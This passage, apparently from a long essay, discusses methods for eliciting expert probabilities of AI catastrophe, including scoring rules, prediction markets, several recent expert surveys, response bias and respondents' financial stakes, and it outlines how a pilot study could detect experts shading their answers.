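Their model also shows how much reasons add to experts' probabilities. Suppose an event starts at even odds, one expert's evidence typically moves the odds to 2.7 to 1, and half of any expert's evidence overlaps with any other's. If experts report only probabilities, the typical odds never pass about 7 to 1, however many experts there are. If they also give reasons, the odds can reach about 15 to 1, under a middling assumption about how quickly new experts run out of new things to say. Under the most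 pessimistic assumption, the limit is the same with or without reasons, but the group approaches it faster with them.

A variant of this scheme does not need an outcome. The organiser reads the reports himself, and after each one there is a small chance that the process ends. When it ends, he scores everyone against his final belief. An expert whose explanation moved him from 5% to 8% earns money if he ends at 12% and loses money if he ends at 4%. Someone who misleads him early has to expect that later experts will correct the mistake.

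For Trout's purposes, this would let independent experts challenge a developer's reassuring argument. But it would give up one attraction of his survey, that developers needn't reveal the private evidence behind their estimates. An expert also couldn't correct a claim based on tests she isn't allowed to see. Srinivasan and colleagues have proofs but no experiment yet, and their proofs assume that experts care only about payment and effort.

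Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, give another reason to let experts talk. In a version of their example, an illness has three equally likely causes. One doctor privately knows that it isn't the second, and another knows that it isn't the third. Each honestly gives the first cause a 50% chance, though together they have enough evidence to be certain. An organiser could publish these answers and use the truth serum again, but the doctors wouldn't know whether they had ruled out the same cause. Their next answer could be anything from 50% to 100%, depending on how likely they think that is.

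Unlike the serum, Osipov and Osipov's proposal has experts trade shares in a hypothesis, using play money, while they discuss it in a chat. When trading ends, a random draw settles the bets. If the final price is 70 cents on the dollar, the draw has a 70% chance of counting the hypothesis as true. The organiser then gives real rewards in proportion to each person's play money. An expert with a proof can buy shares cheaply, post the proof in the chat, and profit as the price rises.

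They cite a laboratory market in which traders bet on the order in which three genes activate one another. Traders who held separate pieces of evidence and could communicate only through prices failed to combine it in half the cases, but when all the evidence was public, the final price was right every time. The experimenters supplied that evidence, so nobody could profit by posting something false. In the proposed market, an AI developer could bet that its product is safe and then fill the chat with misleading reassurance. If nobody refuted it before trading ended, the developer would probably profit, and would keep the money even if a disaster later proved it wrong.

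## Surveys of AI experts and the stakes of those who answer

Most published estimates of AI risk come from a simpler method than reciprocal scoring or the truth serum. An organiser emails a list of experts, asks each for a probability, and pays them nothing or the same amount whatever they answer. The research group AI Impacts, for example, pays about $50 for a survey that takes roughly 15 minutes, according to its *FAQ*.

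A flat fee avoids some of the distortions that scoring rules create. A cautious expert has no reason to hedge, because her payment doesn't vary, so these surveys don't need a risk exponent to correct her answers. An expert who expects to die in the catastrophe has no reason to report zero, because she is paid now.

However, the fee does not reduce experts' stakes in what they report. An employee who does not want to annoy her managers can give a low estimate and lose nothing.

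### Four recent surveys

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

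The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the average was 18.3%. The organisers randomly assigned some respondents a version limited to the next 100 years, or one about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

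*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% for the main question in a survey of 2,778 researchers a year earlier. The median then doubled to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. If 49% of respondents had given 10% or more instead of 51%, the median would have been lower.

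The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Separating the scenarios removes some of the disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which accounted for part of the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022.

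*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

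*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the smallest of the four surveys. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and were not asked for probabilities.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 1,580 published AI researchers | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit in the main question | Median 10% |
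| LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI experts on a standing panel | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| LEAP, rapid progress | The same panel | The same | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | By late 2030 | Average 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
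| Field | 111 AI researchers and professionals | None stated | None stated | 43% agree that catastrophic risks are overstated |

The Delphi study's 21.5% and LEAP's 1% both cover the years to 2030, but they describe very different events. LEAP's threshold is a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's experts could count a $100 billion loss, roughly the damage from one of the worst American hurricanes. LEAP's own answers change just as much with the definition. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, compared with the 1% to 5% the same panel gave for a catastrophe by that date.

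The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few high answers can raise well above the median. In the AI Impacts survey, the average was nearly twice the median. The Delphi study's 24 risks overlap, so readers can't add their probabilities together. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median probability was 10% for a disaster caused by losing control of AI and 5% for a disaster caused by AI advances of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. Different people answered each question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the gap between these nearly identical questions is as large as many of the effects an organiser might attribute to shading.

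### Who replies

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has said publicly that he read the previous year's questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already believe AI threatens human existence. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many sceptics also declined, the survey would overstate the field's concern even if everyone who answered was honest.

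AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Anyone who quit over the questions about extinction must have been in the remaining 5%, or have looked at the opening pages and left without answering. The median probability of extinction was 5% both among all respondents and among those who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI, a group unlikely to include committed activists.

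Some bias remains possible. In an online discussion of an AI Impacts article, one commenter thought it implausible that views about risk could double or triple a person's chance of responding, given how little the invitation revealed. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were nevertheless twice as likely as everyone else to reply to the 2024 survey, they would make up 34% of the field instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, they would still make up 26%. In either case, the median would fall below 10%.

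Selection can be much stronger when people choose to come to an event about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers whose survey gave 5%. Before the discussion, the audience's median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, though the event also took place more than two years after the survey.

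Respondents may also not have thought about the number at all. People who are not used to probabilities might write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts discusses the strongest evidence for this, a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues. They told one group the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the risk of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. AI Impacts replies that this result is surprising and has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. That is reassuring about published researchers, but trying both formats on them would be better.

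AI researchers also express less alarm when questions are open-ended. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-form answer. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can put the probability of extinction at 10% and still worry more about false information.

### What respondents gain or lose

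Besides company shares and research grants, people who answer these surveys have less obvious stakes. An employee of an AI company may want a job at a competitor. A safety researcher with no financial motive may exaggerate the risks because she thinks the public needs to be frightened into acting. A university professor may have a reason to shade her answers in either direction, depending on who funds her laboratory.

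These stakes give a respondent much less reason to shade her answer in a large anonymous survey than in a small panel. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares, and each percentage point in the published average leads to regulation that cuts their value by 1%. If she believes the probability is 10% but reports zero, she lowers the average of a 12-person panel by 0.83 points and saves about $42,000. Among the 1,489 people who answered AI Impacts' questions about extinction, the same lie would lower the average by less than 0.01 points and save her about $340. The median would hardly move. No government reacts this precisely to a survey, so in practice she would gain even less.

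But she also loses no money by shading her answer, since she gets the same fee either way, so a vague feeling of loyalty might be enough to make her do it. And the calculation doesn't apply when she speaks under her own name, because then her employer, her colleagues and the newspapers react to her answer and not to an average.

Financial interests can bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. One argument against high estimates is that safety researchers inflate the risk because their grants and jobs depend on people worrying about AI. The argument has some force, but AI companies have a financial reason to understate the risk, and they have far more money at stake than safety organisations. If a financial interest discredits a safety researcher's 20%, it should equally discredit a developer's 0.1%.

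Developers can also have a reason to make their technology sound powerful. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may be advertising, or they may know things that other experts don't. They may also have started AI companies because they already expected AI to become extremely powerful.

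Other answers in the AI Impacts survey are weak evidence against a coordinated attempt to raise alarm about AI. Respondents who inflated their figures to slow AI development might also have been expected to ask for a slowdown, but Portfolio reports that 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% preferred slower progress, and 29% were content with the current speed. However, 72% wanted more AI safety research, which could reflect either a hope for safety funding or honest worry.

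Current and former employees of the leading AI laboratories have recently given high figures in public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

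People usually find evidence against interest more convincing, but a high estimate of AI risk from a safety researcher at an AI company only partly qualifies, because the researcher works for the company but on a team that exists because of the danger. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Employees at those two companies who give a high figure may no longer be saying anything their managers would mind.

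Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews filmed by the non-profit Palisade Research. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report on the series, quotes the organisers' admission that the sample is unrepresentative. The organisers approached people through their own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

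Survey organisers also have stakes in the results. Critics have suggested that AI Impacts might want alarming results to please its funders. In the AI Impacts reply, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says that money for this work has been easy to find and that she spends much of it paying respondents so that the sample is less biased. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or the conclusions.

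### Answers by employer

The published breakdowns are too coarse to settle the dispute. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%, so neither group alone accounts for the headline figure. But "industry" includes both a bank's data scientist and an OpenAI employee with millions of dollars in shares. Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models are probably underrepresented, since AI Impacts finds respondents through their publications and those companies publish less than they used to.

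The summary of LEAP's ninth wave combines all experts into one figure. Saeri and colleagues also report their panel's answers only in aggregate, and argue that this, together with anonymity, limits the influence of panel members' interests. Many panel members are named as co-authors of the paper, so outsiders know that they took part but not what they said. But reporting only aggregates also prevents readers from checking whether the members' interests affected their answers.

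Field does compare professions. The figures are average agreement, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree":

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
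| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers are clearly more worried than the other groups. But industry respondents answered much like academics, and with at most 18 people in the industry group, the differences between industry and academia could easily be chance. If money were making industry employees play down the risk, their answers should have stood out from those of academics, who mostly don't own shares in AI companies. Industry respondents were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, an unlikely answer from people trying to protect their employers from regulation.

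The safety group is even smaller, with about ten people at most, and most of them came from Field's own fellowship programme in Cambridge. They were more worried than the other respondents, and also more likely to think that existing methods can lead to general intelligence and that people won't be able to turn off a misbehaving system. Someone who honestly believes both will naturally worry more. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

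People with different jobs can give different answers even if nobody shades their answer. Suppose that half of 1,000 young researchers put the risk at 20% and half at 2%. One in ten of the more worried half takes a job in AI safety, and one in a hundred of the others does. The safety field then has 50 people who put the risk at 20% and five who put it at 2%, so its median is 20%. Of the other 945 researchers, 495 put the risk at 2%, so their median is 2%. The tenfold gap between the medians comes entirely from people choosing work that fits their beliefs.

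People also leave jobs that conflict with their beliefs. Nanda said he would quit if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, another of Palisade's interviewees, had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. A survey of current laboratory staff therefore misses some of the people most alarmed by the work, and a survey of former staff overrepresents them.

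A job can also change what someone sincerely believes. An employee may see test results that outsiders don't, or she may gradually persuade herself that the danger is small, since it would be hard to go to work believing otherwise. In the second case her stake biases her belief, but she isn't shading her answer, so neither anonymity nor a payment scheme that rewards honesty will change it.

To detect shading, an organiser has to ask comparable people under different conditions, or ask the same people about different things, as the study of banking analysts did. Nobody seems to have done this properly for AI risk. The nearest thing is an informal comparison in a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter noticed that the survey's estimates seemed notably higher than those the philosophers Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith had published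 under their own names. One would expect this difference if people lower their figures in public. But Ord's estimate covered only the next 100 years and Carlsmith's covered only one type of disaster before 2070, and the commenter warned that most such estimates aren't directly comparable.

### Probabilities without a reference class

Some critics think it does not matter who shades their answers, because the probabilities mean so little to begin with. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. Those past cases are called a reference class, and human extinction caused by AI has none. Astronomers have little history of large asteroid impacts either, but they can calculate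 the risk from physics, and there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on it.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because someone can be excellent at predicting elections and still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare disasters. If she puts the chance of a disaster at 1% when it is really 0.1%, about 300 occasions on which it could have happened would have to pass without one before her estimate looked clearly wrong. No forecaster has a record that long on anything resembling AI extinction.

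The lack of a reference class also makes shading easier to hide. A stock analyst who forecasts earnings far above everybody else's has to explain why, and investors find out within months whether she was right. An AI expert can give any figure from 0.1% to 50%, and some respected experts will have given a similar one. Experts disagree widely even on narrower questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites LEAP's 2025 question on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave figures around 81% or higher, and another quarter gave 30% or lower.

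AI Impacts offers two replies. One is that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone assumes something about the risk. The guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guess of the official who decides. This only partly answers the objection, because an official can also admit that the probability is unknown and prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Reporting requirements and better computer security might be such policies, but a worldwide ban on training large models probably would not.

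The other reply, which is more modest and more convincing, is that the surveys show some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which others used to deny. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a respondent who says 10% believes 5% or 20%. The number matters much more if a government wants to use it to set an insurance fee, as in Trout's proposal. AI Impacts describes the answers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

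Forecasters can also break the question into parts that can be checked. LEAP's experts, for example, forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, and the median expert gives a 50% chance that it will happen by 2030. Within a few years the institute will know which experts were right about government policy and AI progress. But in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relationship with their estimates of long-range risk, so better scores on the parts may do little to settle the disagreement about the original question.

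### What a pilot would have to test

No published trial appears to have used risk-adjusted ticket allocation to elicit experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The Hewlett-Packard method worked on questions that resolved within minutes or months, and the 2022 tournament used other formats. A pilot would first have to deal with the fact that the catastrophe question can't pay out. The organiser could let experts place tickets on AI questions that resolve within a year, such as the size of the largest reported AI accident or the date of the first government restriction on a release, and pay them a flat fee to state their probability of catastrophe separately.

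At least four things in this design could change people's answers, so the organiser should vary each of them at random:

| What the organiser varies | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether experts answer in percentages or tickets, for the same flat fee | How much the format alone changes the answers |
| Whether experts who use tickets get a flat fee or a logarithmic payment | How much payment changes effort and caution |
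| Whether the organiser publishes each expert's name beside her answers | Shading because of who will see the answer |
| Whether the organiser sends the answers to a regulator straight away | Shading because of the decision |

The ticket format needs a separate test because of the lightning experiment. If people give lower figures when they think in terms of one in a thousand, switching from percentages to 1,000 tickets might lower their estimates regardless of their stakes or caution. An organiser who introduced tickets, payments and anonymity together couldn't tell which had changed the estimates.

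The organiser can estimate risk exponents without a separate group of experts, by fitting each person's exponent on half of the questions that resolve and testing whether it improves the forecasts on the other half. The adjusted forecasts should be compared with plain ticket allocations combined in the same way, because in four of the five original sessions the exponents added nothing on average. The payments have to stay the same size, since an expert's exponent depends on how much money is at risk.

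The two tests of shading require the organiser to know each expert's stakes. Someone outside the research team could record whether each expert works for an AI company, how much of its equity she owns, and who funds her, then give the organiser only a code for her broad group. The organiser should analyse the groups separately because AI lab employees and safety researchers might shade in opposite directions. An average over both could then show no change even if everyone were shading heavily.

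Experts should agree to take part before they learn whether their names will appear. Otherwise those with the most to lose will drop out of the named group, and the organiser will wrongly conclude that being named changed how experts answered. The organiser must also keep any promise to send answers to a regulator, or experts will not trust the next survey.

If laboratory employees gave a median of 5% under their own names and 10% anonymously, that would be good evidence that they shade their answers to suit their employers. Answers to AI Impacts' survey vary so widely that an organiser would need about 80 named and 80 anonymous respondents for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large. If an earlier answer from the same person explained half of the variation, 40 of each would be enough. A panel of a dozen experts would be too small to show whether people shade their answers,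 though it could show whether they understand the tickets.

Even a successful pilot would leave much of the catastrophe estimate unscored. Suppose an expert gives rapid AI progress by 2030 a 60% chance, and accepts LEAP's median figures of 10% for an AI catastrophe this century if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If those are the only two possibilities, her overall estimate is 6.8%. The organiser can score her 60%, because everyone will know by 2030 how fast AI has progressed. But she can keep that figure, change the 10% to 3%, and so lower her overall estimate to 2.6% without risking any of her payment.
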